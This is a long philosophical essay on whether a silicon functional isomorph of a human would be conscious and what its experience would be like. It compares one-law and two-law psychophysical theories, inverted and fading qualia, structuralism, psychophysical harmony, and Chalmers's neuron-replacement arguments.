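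Colour experience has further asymmetries. Dark yellow is brown, which looks quite different from yellow, but dark blue still looks blue. The philosopher C. L. Hardin adds that red is a warm colour and green a cool one. Block replies that warmth and coolness could be inverted too, and points out that we don't know how much of these associations comes from culture. The asymmetry in distinguishable steps is harder to dismiss this way.

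If human colour space has no symmetry, a structure law would fix much more than it first appeared to. As long as the isomorph had the same set of colour experiences as humans, each would have to be in its usual place, and tomatoes would look red to it. The table with *T*-red for neurons and *T*-blue for silicon would be impossible, and a separate character law would be unnecessary.

*Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) objects that many rearrangements satisfy Palmer's constraints, and that the constraints depend on contingent features of our visual systems. The contingency is a serious problem for a functionalist who wants to define the character of experience. It matters less for a law applied to a functional isomorph of a human, because the isomorph shares the relevant organization of our visual systems, including the asymmetries.

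But a law of nature should also cover creatures unlike us. Shoemaker points out that someone who saw only black, white and grey could have an inverted twin to whom everything looked like a photographic negative. Block suggests that genetic engineering might produce close relatives of ours with symmetrical colour spaces, and thinks it would be odd for functionalism to be true of some people's colour experiences and not others'. It would be similarly odd if substrate affected the colour experience of Block's engineered people but not ours. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon avoid this oddity by arguing that every possible quality space is asymmetrical, which would mean that the 12-hue creature can't exist.

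### Colours that no human being has seen

We have been assuming that the isomorph's experiences are of kinds that humans have. Suppose instead that silicon produces colour experiences unlike any of ours, but with exactly the same pattern of similarities and differences. For example, the experience that replaces red is more like the one that replaces orange than the one that replaces blue. The asymmetries of human colour space don't rule this out, because the new space has the same asymmetries.

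If *n* sets of qualities have the right structure and share no qualities, and the structure has *s* symmetries, then there are *n* × *s* ways to assign one of these sets to the colours. With two sets, the 12-hue creature's isomorph has 2 × 24 = 48 possible schemes of experience. A space without symmetry has *s* = 1, so the number is *n*. The asymmetry determines where each quality must go once we know which set the isomorph has, but we can't work out the set from the asymmetry.

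We have no examples of such alien qualities, and can't imagine one. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human beings had every colour quality there could be. A two-law theorist can therefore say that organization fixes the structure of experience and that the substrate determines which qualities occupy the places in it. (Whether each substrate would have enough qualities to go round is a question for the next section.)

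Anyone who thinks that the occupant of a functional role determines what an experience is like needs a further reason to think that every possible occupant is an experience. *On Leaving Out What It's Like* considers the proposal that qualities are the neural states that play the relevant functional roles in human beings, and notes that this would explain how inverted and absent qualia are both possible. A silicon system would have some other state in the role of red. That state might be a different quality, or it might be an electrical state that doesn't feel like anything, just as the electrical computer has no fluid.

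### Is there anything besides structure?

Structuralists about phenomenal character hold that what it is like to see red consists entirely in how the experience resembles and differs from others, which leaves nothing for the substrate to determine. Holger Lyre and others have developed views of this kind. *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) defends an earlier, related view. It identifies experiences with functions that carry information and control behaviour, and treats their qualities as relational properties of informational states. It argues that this view is simpler than adding qualities to the functions, and explains why the structure of experience matches the organization of the brain. If structuralism is true, the supposed alien colours are our colours, because they have the same structure.

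Rapaport (2022) compares qualities to numbers in *A Role for Qualia*. Mathematicians can use different sets to play the role of the number 3, such as {{{∅}}} or {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}. Each follows the set that plays the role of 2 in its own system, and arithmetic works equally well with either. Rapaport thinks that a physical state can similarly play the role of red for a computational system. The dispute about structuralism is over whether it also makes no difference to experience which state plays the role.

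The circle of 12 hues is a problem for structuralists. Every hue has exactly the same pattern of relations to the others, with two hues at each distance from 1 to 5 and one at distance 6. If that pattern were all there was to a hue, nothing would distinguish one hue from another. A structuralist can follow Hilbert and Kalderon and deny that such a space is possible. Alternatively, she can say that there are 12 different hues but that all 24 assignments describe the same experiences. She can add that George's changes were real because he could compare the new colours with ones he remembered, whereas the isomorph has no memories of how tomatoes look to anyone else.

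A more general problem concerns what the structure consists of. We can define a "distance" between any 12 objects, even teacups, that matches the distances between the hues. The mathematician Max Newman raised this sort of difficulty for Bertrand Russell in 1928. To say anything substantial about experience, a structuralist has to specify the relation. If it is felt resemblance, it seems to hold because of how the experiences feel. Scarlet looks more like orange than like blue because of how each looks. If it is Shoemaker's functional relation, we still need a reason to think that there is nothing more to an experience than its place in a network of such relations.

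Many people find structuralism hard to believe. *Materialism and Qualia* describes the suspicion that functional descriptions are too abstract to capture the essential features of sensory experience. A person who had never seen colours could learn every distance in human colour space and still not know what red looks like. Structuralists can borrow a reply that Block favours in a similar case, which is that when she finally sees red, she may acquire a new way of thinking about a property she already knew about under another description. This reply shows that her ignorance is compatible with structuralism, but it is not a reason to accept structuralism.

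A law of nature could give structuralists much of what they want without their account of what character is. Even if qualities are more than structure, the laws of nature might assign the same qualities to the same structure in every substrate. This would be Chalmers's version of the one-law view, *E* = *L*(*F*).

### Could the full role of pain feel pleasant?

Shoemaker used colours in most of his examples because he thought it much less problematic that colours might look different to different people than that pain might feel radically different to them. It is also easier to separate seeing blue from how blue looks than to separate pain from how it feels.

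Suppose the isomorph puts its hand on a hot stove. It snatches the hand away, swears, wants the feeling to stop and believes the feeling is awful. Could this state feel pleasant because the isomorph is made of silicon?

A structure law limited to similarities would allow agony and bliss to change places. If feelings are put on a scale from −10 for agony to +10 for bliss, turning the scale upside down changes each value *v* to −*v*. The difference between any two feelings stays the same, because |(−*v*) − (−*w*)| = |*v* − *w*|.

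Pleasant and unpleasant feelings have different connections to what we want and do. Block says the inverted spectrum hypothesis is safe as long as colour qualities have no intrinsic connection with behaviour. Pain seems to have such a connection, which may be why it is much harder to imagine a pleasant feeling in the role of pain than a blue experience in the role of red.

One response, which Shoemaker quotes from the philosopher Don Locke, is that a sensation is a pain because bodily damage causes it and it leads to pain behaviour, however it feels. On this view, the isomorph is certainly in pain. But this settles only whether the word "pain" applies, not whether the isomorph's state is pleasant. A view that Alan Donagan attributes to Wittgenstein is more useful here because it limits how much the character of the experience can vary. It holds that two people both have toothache if each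 has "something frightful" that they would naturally express by holding their jaws and grimacing, even if its inner character otherwise differs between them.

Whether functional organization can guarantee that a feeling is unpleasant depends on what unpleasantness is. Perhaps a feeling is unpleasant because the person who has it wants to be rid of it, and not merely as a means to something else. Someone who learns to enjoy the burn of chilli may have much the same burning sensation as before but a different attitude to it. Shoemaker thinks functional accounts are most plausible for desires and beliefs. If a functional account of desire is correct, and so is this account of unpleasantness, then organization settles that the isomorph's feeling is unpleasant. The substrate could still affect whether the feeling burned, throbbed or had some quality unknown to us.

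Others would reverse the explanation and say that we want pain to stop because it feels bad. If the badness is part of the quality itself, we can suppose without contradiction that the isomorph's state feels pleasant. Something other than felt badness would then have to make the isomorph pull its hand away, just as something other than fluid moves the parts of an electrical computer.

The isomorph would then be badly wrong about its own experience. When it calls a tomato "red", it is right about the tomato even if the tomato looks blue to it. But when it says that its hand feels awful, it is talking about the feeling, so it would be mistaken every time it was hurt. As with ersatz pain, this counts against a law that would allow the case, though it does not prove the case impossible. If we accept a structure law, we do so because our judgments about how similar our experiences are seem accurate.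 Our judgments about which feelings are bad seem at least as reliable, so anyone who thinks organization fixes how alike two colours look should also expect it to fix whether a burn hurts.

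## Where two separate laws would have to agree

If the presence law and the character law each hold independently, we should be able to apply them separately to the silicon isomorph and check whether the results are consistent.

Given the isomorph's functional organization, the presence law implies that it is conscious, and given its substrate, the character law implies that the tomato looks blue to it. But the character law's input must include the state of the silicon, because the isomorph is still silicon when it looks at a lime, and tomatoes and limes should not look the same to it. Suppose that a certain pattern of charge, σ, occurs in the chips whenever the isomorph sees a tomato, and that the character law pairs σ with a blue experience.

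Many other patterns of charge occur in the machine at the same moment, including some in its power supply. Either each of them adds a quality to the machine's experience, which is hard to believe, or something picks out σ as the one that matters for how the tomato looks. The obvious candidate is σ's causal role, since tomatoes cause σ and σ causes the isomorph to say "red". That role is a fact about organization, so the character law already seems to need some of the presence law's input.

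### A brain made of water pipes

Suppose engineers use water, pipes and valves to build a machine with the same organization as a human, and the character law covers neurons and silicon but not water. The presence law implies that the machine is conscious, but no law determines what its experience is like. Then either the machine is conscious in no particular way, or its experience has a character that no law fixes, or it is not conscious and the presence law is false.

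Laws of nature can fail to cover the things that exist. Cutter and Saad, in *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, compare the laws to a rulebook and the state of the universe to the pieces on a board. A chess rulebook doesn't cover checkers pieces, and a universe could likewise have laws about one kind of particle but contain only another. They call such a universe "stillborn" because its laws never produce a second state from the first.

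In a stillborn universe the gap leads to no contradiction, because nothing requires anything to happen. The checkers pieces stay where they are. The gap in the character law is worse, because the presence law requires that there be an experience. It is as if the rules required every piece to move on every turn but didn't specify how some of the pieces move.

Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks why the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe in a way that results in conscious experiences. On the one-law view, the match can fail because the law doesn't cover a system, which then has no experience. The two-law view also allows a system to match one law but not the other.

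Perhaps nobody could build the pipe machine. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* mentions the hypothesis that the laws of nature sharply limit which materials can realize the organization that consciousness requires. If only neurons and similar cells can realize it, the character law has no gap that matters, but no silicon machine could have the blue experiences that the law assigns to silicon. If neurons and silicon can realize it but water can't, the two-law view avoids the problem only by luck, because the materials that physics rules out happen to be the ones that the character law omits.

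### A calculator that ought to see blue

The laws can also disagree in the other direction. Pattern σ might occur in a pocket calculator, which has nothing like the organization of a brain. The character law pairs σ with a blue experience, but it is unclear whether the calculator would have one.

If the human organization is enough for consciousness but not necessary for it, the calculator can have a blue experience. The character law then makes things conscious without the presence law, and it would have done the same for the isomorph. If that organization is also necessary, the two laws contradict each other.

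If the two psychophysical laws are exceptionless and contradict each other about any calculator in which σ occurs, they jointly imply that σ never occurs in a calculator. Cutter and Saad imagine a similar case, in which two kinds of object each have an unstoppable power to annihilate the other while continuing to exist. Both could not exist at the same moment, since their powers would entail incompatible things about what happens next. But σ is only a pattern of charge, which an engineer could presumably produce in a calculator. The laws about experience would have to prevent this, and on Chalmers's dualism such laws never interfere with physics.

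Someone who believes in unexperienced qualities can say the calculator has a blue quality that nobody experiences. That avoids the contradiction but brings back the conjunctive model of consciousness and its problems.

### Twelve hues and four qualities

The creature described earlier distinguishes 12 hues, equally spaced around a circle. Suppose its isomorph were built from a material for which the character law supplies only four colour qualities. The machine would need at least 12 physically different states to distinguish the hues, so the law would have to assign some of them the same quality.

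The 12 hues form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and the machine can tell the two hues in every pair apart. Yet if each of the four qualities covers three hues, 12 of these pairs look exactly alike to it. If the qualities cover unequal numbers of hues, more pairs look alike. The machine's similarity judgments also fail to match its experience. Suppose hues 0, 1 and 2 share a quality and hue 3 has a different one. The machine judges that 2 is more like 3 than like 0, because 2 and 3 are neighbours on the circle, but in its experience 2 is exactly like 0 and unlike 3.

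This conflicts with a structure law, on which organization also fixes how experiences resemble one another, but not with a bare presence law, which requires only that the machine has some experience. A two-law theorist could give up the structure law, but would then have to accept a machine that is wrong about which colours look alike to it. Chalmers describes such a case, a functional isomorph called Joe who claims to experience all sorts of subtly different reds when many of them are the same in his experience. Chalmers allows that Joe may be logically possible but finds it very implausible that the laws of nature permit him.

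A better response is that four qualities can yield more than four hues, as our own four unique hues do. If the machine's four qualities can mix, and there are two mixtures between each neighbouring pair, it has 4 + (4 × 2) = 12 hues. But something must determine how much of each quality goes into hue 1. If hue 1's place on the circle determines this, the character law again takes organization as an input. Some other material might also supply four qualities that don't mix, just as a sound and a smell have no mixture halfway between them.

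### What the repairs would cost

A two-law theorist could extend the character law to every possible substrate. If the law is a list, it needs an entry for each material in which anyone could build the organization, and the list might leave some out. A general formula would be better. Cutter and Saad point out that some principles can hardly fail to apply, such as the principle that any collection of objects composes a further object. A character law based on something every physical system has, such as energy, would be just as unlikely to leave gaps.

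Such a formula would have to give the 12-hue machine enough qualities. Assigning a different quality to every physically different state would do this, but a brain is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so tomatoes would never look quite the same twice. The formula therefore has to assign qualities based only on the physical differences that the system uses to tell things apart, and which differences those are depends on the system's organization.

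Extending the character law also worsens the calculator problem, because the law now covers bathwater and gravel. Unless something restricts it, the result is panpsychism, which Saad (2022) defines in *Harmony in a panpsychist world* as the view that consciousness is ubiquitous among physical entities. The presence law would then be true but redundant, since everything with the human organization would be conscious anyway.

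The natural restriction is that the character law applies only where there is presence:

If *x* is conscious and *x* is in state σ, then *x* has a blue experience.

This deals with the calculator, but it makes the character law depend on the presence law for one of its inputs. That is a real drawback, though perhaps a tolerable one. The condition must be that *x* is conscious, not that *x* has the right organization. The law "if *x* has the human organization and is in state σ, then *x* has a blue experience" would handle the calculator just as well, but it would by itself imply that the isomorph is conscious, which would make the presence law redundant. The two-law theorist therefore needs *being conscious* to appear in a law as a condition, separately from any particular way of being conscious. Someone who thinks that things are conscious only in virtue of their total experiences will find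 this backwards, since the law would use the determinable, being conscious, to explain the determinate experience that makes the thing conscious.

The restriction doesn't help with the machine made of pipes, which is conscious but still has no entry in the character law. The theorist could instead restrict the presence law, so that the human organization guarantees consciousness only in materials that the character law covers. But then presence depends on the substrate after all. The pipe machine has the same organization as the conscious silicon isomorph but is not conscious, which makes it a case of absent qualia. The only reason for excluding pipes is that the character law assigns them no experience. It would be more natural to say that a system with this organization is conscious *because* the character law assigns it an experience.

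Finally, the theorist could keep the two laws for neurons and silicon and give answer (a) or answer (b) for everything else. The pipe machine's experience would then have no determinate character, or one that no law fixes. This option has all the difficulties of those answers, and the theorist would also have to explain why laws settle what experience is like in neurons and silicon but not in other materials. It doesn't help with the calculator either.

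### One law in two parts

The successful repairs are compatible. The presence law, which settles whether something is conscious, covers everything with the right organization. The character law, which settles what its experience is like, covers conscious systems of every substrate and nothing else. It takes enough of a system's organization into account to assign a suitable quality to each distinction the system makes. Combining the repairs raises the question of whether these are still two laws.

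We can test whether the presence law and the character law are independent by asking whether we could change one and leave the other as it is. This is a better test than whether we write them as one function or two, since we have seen that the notation doesn't show how many laws there are. If we extend the presence law to snails, the character law must also supply an experience for snails. If we delete silicon from the character law, the presence law must also exclude silicon, or silicon systems would be conscious with no law settling what their experience is like. We could swap red and blue in the character law's entry for silicon without affecting the presence law. But a single law *L* allows this too, since changing one of its entries from *T*-red to *T*-blue doesn't affect which systems have experiences. So a two-law theorist can freely make only the changes that a one-law theorist can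 also make, because the changes that would have shown the laws to be independent require changing both.

A single law can have a result with two aspects. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, suggests a form that psychophysical laws might take:

For any *x*, if *x* is in physical-functional state *P*, then *x* consciously represents the quality *f*(*P*).

Here *f* is a systematic function from physical states to qualities such as red. These are colours that seem to be on the surfaces of things, though nothing actually has them. Conscious representation is a relation that Pautz does not reduce to anything else. Every conscious being stands in this relation to some quality, which accounts for presence, and the quality differs between beings, which accounts for character.

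If laws have this form, our three machines cause no conflict between laws. This law can't put the pipe machine in the relation of conscious representation without supplying a quality for it to represent, just as nobody can be a sibling without being somebody's sibling. If *f* has no value for pipes, the machine has no experience. The calculator has an experience if and only if its state is among the *P*s. The 12-hue machine may still get only four qualities, which would be strange, but no law would require 12.

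Someone who wants the substrate to matter can include it in *P*. But this form doesn't guarantee that everything with the human organization is conscious. For that, *f* must have a value for the human organization in every material, and we again have to ask why it would.

### Nomological danglers

An older objection applies to even a single psychophysical law. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), J. J. C. Smart used Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for sensations that are not brain processes but are connected to them by special laws. Physics would explain everything except these sensations, which would need laws that explain nothing else.

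Smart considered the reply that Chalmers would later give, that electromagnetism was also new to people who knew only mechanics. He expected physicists to discover new kinds of fundamental laws, but only about simple things, such as whatever particles turn out to be basic. A psychophysical law would instead connect a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. He said such laws "have a queer 'smell' to them", and he rejected both the danglers and their laws.

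The fact that a fundamental law about pain seems suspect is not much of an argument against it, but Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, turns this suspicion into a dilemma about what to put on the law's physical side. A neural property is too high-level. Nobody would take seriously an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which the activation of the visual cortex had its own fundamental law. We could replace the neural property with a list of all the particle arrangements that realize it, but the list would be enormous and its members would have little in common. Schaffer thinks that neither kind of property belongs in a fundamental law. He allows exceptions for some derived properties, such as acceleration, but those have precise definitions and make the equations much simpler.

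The presence law looks especially vulnerable to this. Its input is a functional organization that neurons, chips and pipes could all share, so the list of arrangements would have to cover every material that could have that organization. The character law also needs organization, as we have just seen, either directly or by way of presence, so it might not avoid the problem even if its input includes something like a pattern of charge. Chalmers's version of the one-law view has organization as its input too, so Schaffer's dilemma does not by itself favour one law over two, though it makes it harder to treat both laws as fundamental.

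The two-law theorist can reply that neither law is fundamental, in which case each must follow from something more basic. If both follow from the same basic law, their agreement is no longer mysterious, but then there is only one underlying law. If they follow from different basic laws, we still need to explain why those laws agree.

Some physicalists avoid danglers altogether. If a pain simply is a certain brain process, no law has to connect the two. But Pautz notes that other physicalists do not avoid them, because they hold that experiences are distinct from physical states and follow from them with metaphysical necessity. These physicalists need the same list of connections as the dualist, even if the connections are necessary.

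### Why experience fits function

Most people enjoy the taste of an orange and eat more of it, and are disgusted by rotten meat and spit it out. Pautz imagines a physically identical world in which different psychophysical laws reverse the tastes, so people eagerly eat oranges that taste to them like rotten meat and say that they taste great. In another of his examples, every brain state produces the same experience, a lukewarm feeling all over the body, but people still discuss paintings and flee from fires as they do now.

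In our world, experiences generally fit what we say and do, which philosophers call psychophysical harmony. Saad argues that this fit would be unlikely to arise by chance. Any given experience provides a reason for only a few of the things a person might do or believe next, and at any moment a person has only a few of the experiences she might have. If we switched the experiences of two people chosen at random and left everything else about them alone, most of the fit would disappear. Unlikely things do happen by chance, but Saad thinks this fit invites another explanation, as a sonnet typed by a monkey would.

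Natural selection can explain why animals avoid rotten meat. But as Saad points out, drawing on work by Dustin Crummett, Brian Cutter and Philip Goff, selection can't explain why disgust goes with avoidance rather than eating, because it works with whatever causal roles experiences already have. If disgust had accompanied the state that makes animals eat, the same animals would have survived.

Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, sets out the resulting argument against dualism. If physical events don't necessitate experiences, there are possible worlds with our physical history and very different psychophysical laws. In most of them experience and behaviour don't fit together, so it seems lucky that ours do. Pautz treats this as a serious problem for dualism. Cutter and Crummett use it as an argument for theism, arguing that a god might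 have chosen harmonious laws. Saad argues that harmony supports panpsychism, because if nearly everything is conscious, the harmonious minds we know about are a small part of a much larger collection that is mostly not harmonious, and we would expect some harmony in a large enough collection.

Gómez-Torrente defends dualism. He argues that only a mind whose experiences seem fairly complete and accurate to it could take scientific or philosophical questions seriously. Anyone who wonders about harmony will therefore seem to herself to live in a harmonious world, and this is no surprise if many worlds with different psychophysical laws actually exist. But if there is only one world, the fact that we couldn't have asked the question in a disharmonious one doesn't explain why ours is harmonious. Cutter and Saad make the same point about laws in general with John Leslie's example of a prisoner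 who survives a firing squad of 50 sharpshooters. He couldn't have noticed his own death, but he still has good reason to ask why they all missed.

Harmony between experience and behavior seems harder to explain with two laws than with one. On Chalmers's version of the one-law view, what we do and what we experience both depend on functional organization. A single rule could map similar functional states to similar experiences, and states that cause avoidance to unpleasant ones. We would still have to explain why the law follows this rule rather than the reverse, but one rule would cover every material. On the two-law view, the character of experience depends on the material, while systems with the same functional organization behave the same way whatever they are made of and whatever they feel. The character law would therefore have to pair avoidance with unpleasant feelings separately for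 each material. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is equally likely to pair avoidance with unpleasant or with pleasant feelings, independently for each of ten materials. The probability that it pairs avoidance with unpleasant feelings in all ten is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 2 for a law that ignores the material.

We shouldn't put too much weight on this number. These probabilities measure, at best, how plausible each possibility is before we look at the evidence. They aren't physical chances, because no process selected the laws. More importantly, all our evidence of harmony comes from creatures with neurons, so a two-law theorist doesn't have to explain harmony in silicon. She can say that silicon isomorphs would feel pleasure when they burned their hands. But if she expects them to be as harmonious as we are, as most people who hope for conscious machines presumably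 do, she is relying on a coincidence that the one-law theorist doesn't need.

A defender of two laws can avoid the coincidence by letting the substrate determine less. If organization fixes which experiences are alike and which are unpleasant, the fit in those respects is no more puzzling than it is on the one-law view. The substrate then determines only the remaining character, such as whether tomatoes look red or blue. Even this may disturb the fit. Pautz suggests that an experience of a red, round thing may by its nature give a person reason to believe that something red and round is there. An isomorph with a blue experience would then have reason to believe that the tomato is blue, while confidently calling it "red". There is no mismatch if its word "red" just means the colour that normally gives it this experience. But the more we think experiences provide reasons by their own nature,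 the less we can leave to the substrate without disturbing the fit.

### Two forces and one acceleration

A two-law theorist's best answer is that physics also has separate laws that jointly fix a single state. Suppose a charged ball is falling between two electrically charged plates. Gravity alone would accelerate it downward at 9.8 metres per second squared, and the electric force alone would accelerate it upward at 5.8. Together they accelerate it downward at 4.0. Neither force law determines that figure by itself, yet nobody concludes that the two are parts of one law, or that it is a miracle that they yield a single acceleration.

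Gravity and the electric force can together determine how a ball moves, so two laws can share one result. If the ball has no charge, the electric force on it is zero, and gravity alone determines its motion. But a presence law, which settles whether a system is conscious, would leave the system conscious in no particular way without a character law to settle what its experience is like. There is no "zero character" that would fill the gap. Forces can also be added together because they are quantities of the same kind, which "conscious" and "blue" are not.

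Other laws in physics apply to the same state under different conditions. On John von Neumann's interpretation of quantum mechanics, a system's state usually changes smoothly, according to Schrödinger's equation, but it "collapses" to a definite result when someone makes a measurement. The two laws would conflict if they applied at the same time, and whether a measurement occurs determines which one applies. This is close to a character law that applies only where there is presence. But the precedent is not encouraging because, as Schaffer notes, it is now widely accepted that measurement has no place in a fundamental law.

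Conservation of momentum is a better model. If it constrains the forces between colliding balls, it is no accident that the force laws agree with it. If the presence law constrains character laws in the same way, a character law that does not cover water pipes is as impossible as a force that fails to conserve momentum. This is the strongest form of the two-law view, but it gives up the idea that the two laws operate side by side on different inputs. Its defender would also have to explain why a limit on laws about experience should depend on functional organization.

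## What the neuron-replacement arguments show

On the two-law view, a silicon isomorph of a human being must be conscious, but the silicon can affect what its experience is like. Two thought experiments by Chalmers bear on these claims. In both, surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon chips while preserving her functional organization. He uses "fading qualia" to argue that the isomorph must have some experience, and "dancing qualia" to argue that its experience must be the same as hers. If only the fading argument works, the isomorph must be conscious but its experience may differ from hers, as the two-law view requires. If the dancing argument also works, there are no such differences for a substrate-based character law to explain.

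Chalmers doesn't offer either argument as a proof. He thinks that anyone who rejects his conclusions has to accept something very implausible instead.

### One neuron at a time

A woman at a basketball game sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roaring and has a throbbing headache. Suppose that her silicon isomorph has no experience at all.

Surgeons could turn her brain into the isomorph's in tiny steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job, fitted with converters that translate between the brain's chemical and electrical signals and the chip's digital ones. When they replace the neuron next to it, they can connect the two chips directly and remove the converters between them. They repeat this until no neurons remain. Every system in the series has the same functional organization, so each one cheers at the same moments and complains about the same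 headache.

If the last system has no experience, her experience must either vanish at some step or fade away over many. Chalmers thinks it is very unlikely to vanish at one step. If it did, replacing a single neuron would abolish a rich experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Any particular point for this, such as halfway, would be arbitrary. The surgeons could also divide the crucial step more finely, until replacing a few molecules determined whether she had any experience. Chalmers says that in every fundamental law we know of, one magnitude depends continuously on another.

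Suppose the experience fades. Joe, who is halfway through the replacement, sees a tepid pink where the woman saw bright red, hears a distant rumble and feels a very mild twinge in his head. He still raves about the uniforms and complains about the noise. He is conscious and reasons as well as she does, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers doubts that nature permits such a being, so he concludes that the experience doesn't fade and that the isomorph is conscious.

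The argument needs Joe because an isomorph without experience would not be a clear case of error, since there is arguably nobody there to be mistaken. The series of replacements turns a claim about such a system into a claim about a conscious subject.

John Searle imagined a patient who knows she is going blind as chips replace her neurons, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could correspond to this new belief, because the remaining neurons do what they always did and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done.

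Some real patients are blind and deny it. Chalmers sets them aside because their ability to form beliefs is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as the woman's. Mogensen reports Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is failing completely, and it is natural to call that an impairment. We can't reply that Joe must be healthy because he functions just as a healthy person does, since that assumes that only function matters. The objection is fair, so the argument relies on our finding it hard to believe that someone like Joe could exist, rather than on a neutral test of whether he is rational.

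### Why red could still turn into blue

Chalmers concedes that the fading argument supports only the conclusion that the isomorph has experience, not any conclusion about what that experience is like. Suppose that the isomorph sees blue where the woman sees red. The systems in between might see shades of purple. They would mean something different by "red", but unlike Joe, they would be right about which things look alike, which look different and which look vivid.

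A row of the earlier table can be filled in nine ways. The fading argument counts against the four in which only one material brings experience, but not against the two in which one material brings *T*-red and the other brings *T*-blue. The argument is the best support we have found for the claim that organization fixes presence, though either a single law *L*(*F*, *S*) or an independent presence law could produce this pattern.

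The fading argument relies on the principle that rational conscious beings are generally right about their own experience. This principle also limits what their experience can be like. Even without a series of replacements, it counts against the machine with 12 hues and four qualities, and against an isomorph that feels bliss when it burns its hand. Anyone who accepts the fading argument should therefore accept most of a structure law as well as the claim about presence.

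The concession may also be slightly too generous. Take the creature that sees 12 hues on a circle. If replacing its neurons with silicon rotates the circle, the intermediate systems can rotate it one step at a time and keep every distance between hues the same. But swapping red with green while leaving yellow and blue in place flips the circle over, and no series of rotations can produce a flip. The series of systems would have to jump, moving some hue at least five steps around the circle, or include systems whose hues have the wrong distances between them. For example, the circle might flatten into a line and open out again the other way round. When it was flat, red and green would look alike to a system that insisted they were different, so the system would be wrong about its own experience, as Joe is.

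An extra dimension would avoid this problem, just as we can turn over a paper circle without bending it by lifting it off the table. If there are colours that the creature has never seen, they could supply that dimension, and the intermediate systems could pass through them without changing any of the distances between colours.

### A switch between two circuits

To rule out inverted qualia more generally, Chalmers stops asking about the intermediate systems one by one and compares neighbours. Let *E*₀ be the woman's experience of an apple, *E*₁ the experience after surgeons have replaced a tenth of her brain, and so on up to *E*₁₀, when the whole brain is silicon. If *d* measures how different two experiences are, then

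*d*(*E*₀, *E*₁₀) ≤ *d*(*E*₀, *E*₁) + *d*(*E*₁, *E*₂) + … + *d*(*E*₉, *E*₁₀).

So at least one of the ten steps must cover a tenth or more of the distance from red to blue. Chalmers thinks red and blue are too far apart for all ten steps to be unnoticeable. Two of the systems therefore differ in at most a tenth of their parts, but their experiences differ enough that one person who had both would notice.

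Suppose for simplicity that the woman is one of these systems and the other is called Bill. The apple looks red to her and blue to him. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill from her and install the copy in her head as a backup. Her original circuit and the backup receive the same signals, so their states stay matched, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of her brain.

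She stares at the apple while someone flips the switch. She is now just like Bill, apart from some disconnected neurons, so the apple should look blue to her. When the switch flips back, it should look red again. But her functional organization is the same as it would have been if nobody had touched the switch. She doesn't notice the colours changing, even though she is paying full attention, and she doesn't gasp, lose her train of thought or judge that anything has changed.

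Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading qualia, and concludes that what a system is made of affects neither whether it is conscious nor what its experience is like. He adds that if the material did matter, our own experiences might be changing now without our noticing. The atoms in our neurons are replaced all the time, and evolution would favor keeping the neurons' function stable but not their other properties. A defender of a character law could reply that replacing neurons with silicon changes experience, while replacing one atom with another doesn't. Chalmers sees no principled place to draw that line.

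The same reasoning counts against one version of answer (b), on which chance picks a new colour at every moment, because the colour the apple appears to have would then keep changing even without a switch.

In the 1990s Chalmers considered the dancing argument stronger than the fading argument, but according to Mogensen he has since reversed that ranking. The change helps the two-law view, since only the dancing argument counts directly against a character law that preserves the structure of experience.

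### How much depends on her beliefs

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar identifies two controversial premises in the dancing argument. The first is that flipping the switch can't change the subject's beliefs. The second is that she can't mistakenly believe her experience has stayed the same when it has changed dramatically. Pelczar thinks Chalmers gives little support for the first premise beyond his remark that there is "simply no room" for new beliefs.

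Pelczar tries to supply that support, arguing that beliefs depend only on how a brain maps inputs to outputs. He then imagines replacing a subject's visual cortex with an enormous set of spreadsheets that look up the right output for every input. The rest of her brain receives the same signals, so by his account the switch can't change her beliefs. If her experience can't change without her noticing, she must have the same visual experience with the spreadsheets as with the cortex. The same goes for a brain made entirely of spreadsheets, which is a version of Block's giant look-up table.

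If this is right, the psychophysical laws don't depend even on the brain's internal organization. Many people will conclude instead that the argument contains a mistake. Chalmers can reply that beliefs depend on internal organization, which the spreadsheets alter. But the more an argument relies on the subject's unchanged reports, the harder it is to explain why the laws should depend on anything her reports don't reveal.

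### Small, slow and unattended differences

Chalmers admits several gaps in the dancing qualia argument, including one about speed. A brain wouldn't work normally with a replacement circuit that ran a thousand times too slowly. Surgeons could instead run the experiment on a slowed-down copy of the whole system, so this gap leaves open only the possibility that changing the speed itself changes the colours the subject experiences.

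Another gap in the argument concerns history. Perhaps a person born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where her physical duplicate born in the Northern Hemisphere sees red. The argument doesn't rule this out, because flipping a switch can't change where someone was born. But the law would then have to let a distant event affect her experience without leaving any physical trace, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. For the same reason, the argument doesn't rule out the version of answer (b) on which chance picks a scheme of colours once for life. That law already takes past experience as an input, so it could keep the apple looking red when the switch flips.

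The argument allows very mild inversions as well. If ε is the smallest difference a person can notice, ten unnoticeable steps could add up to almost 10ε. Switching larger parts of the brain at each step would lower this limit, but if surgeons switched half the brain, we might suspect that a new person had replaced the old one, and a new person would have no change to notice. Chalmers suggests that colour experience probably depends on a small part of the visual cortex. If so, one switch could produce the entire inversion, and the argument would allow only inversions smaller than ε.

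Finally, colours might invert at the edge of the visual field while the person attends to something else, and presumably change back when she looks at them. Chalmers considers all these possibilities coherent but arbitrary. A character law limited to mild or unattended differences would also be a poor substitute for the one the two-law view started with, because it could never make a tomato look blue to someone looking at it.

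### Nonreductive functionalism

Chalmers calls his position "nonreductive functionalism". On this view, functional organization is enough for a given experience, but the experience need not be identical to the organization. The connection holds with natural necessity, so the view is compatible with property dualism and some forms of physicalism.

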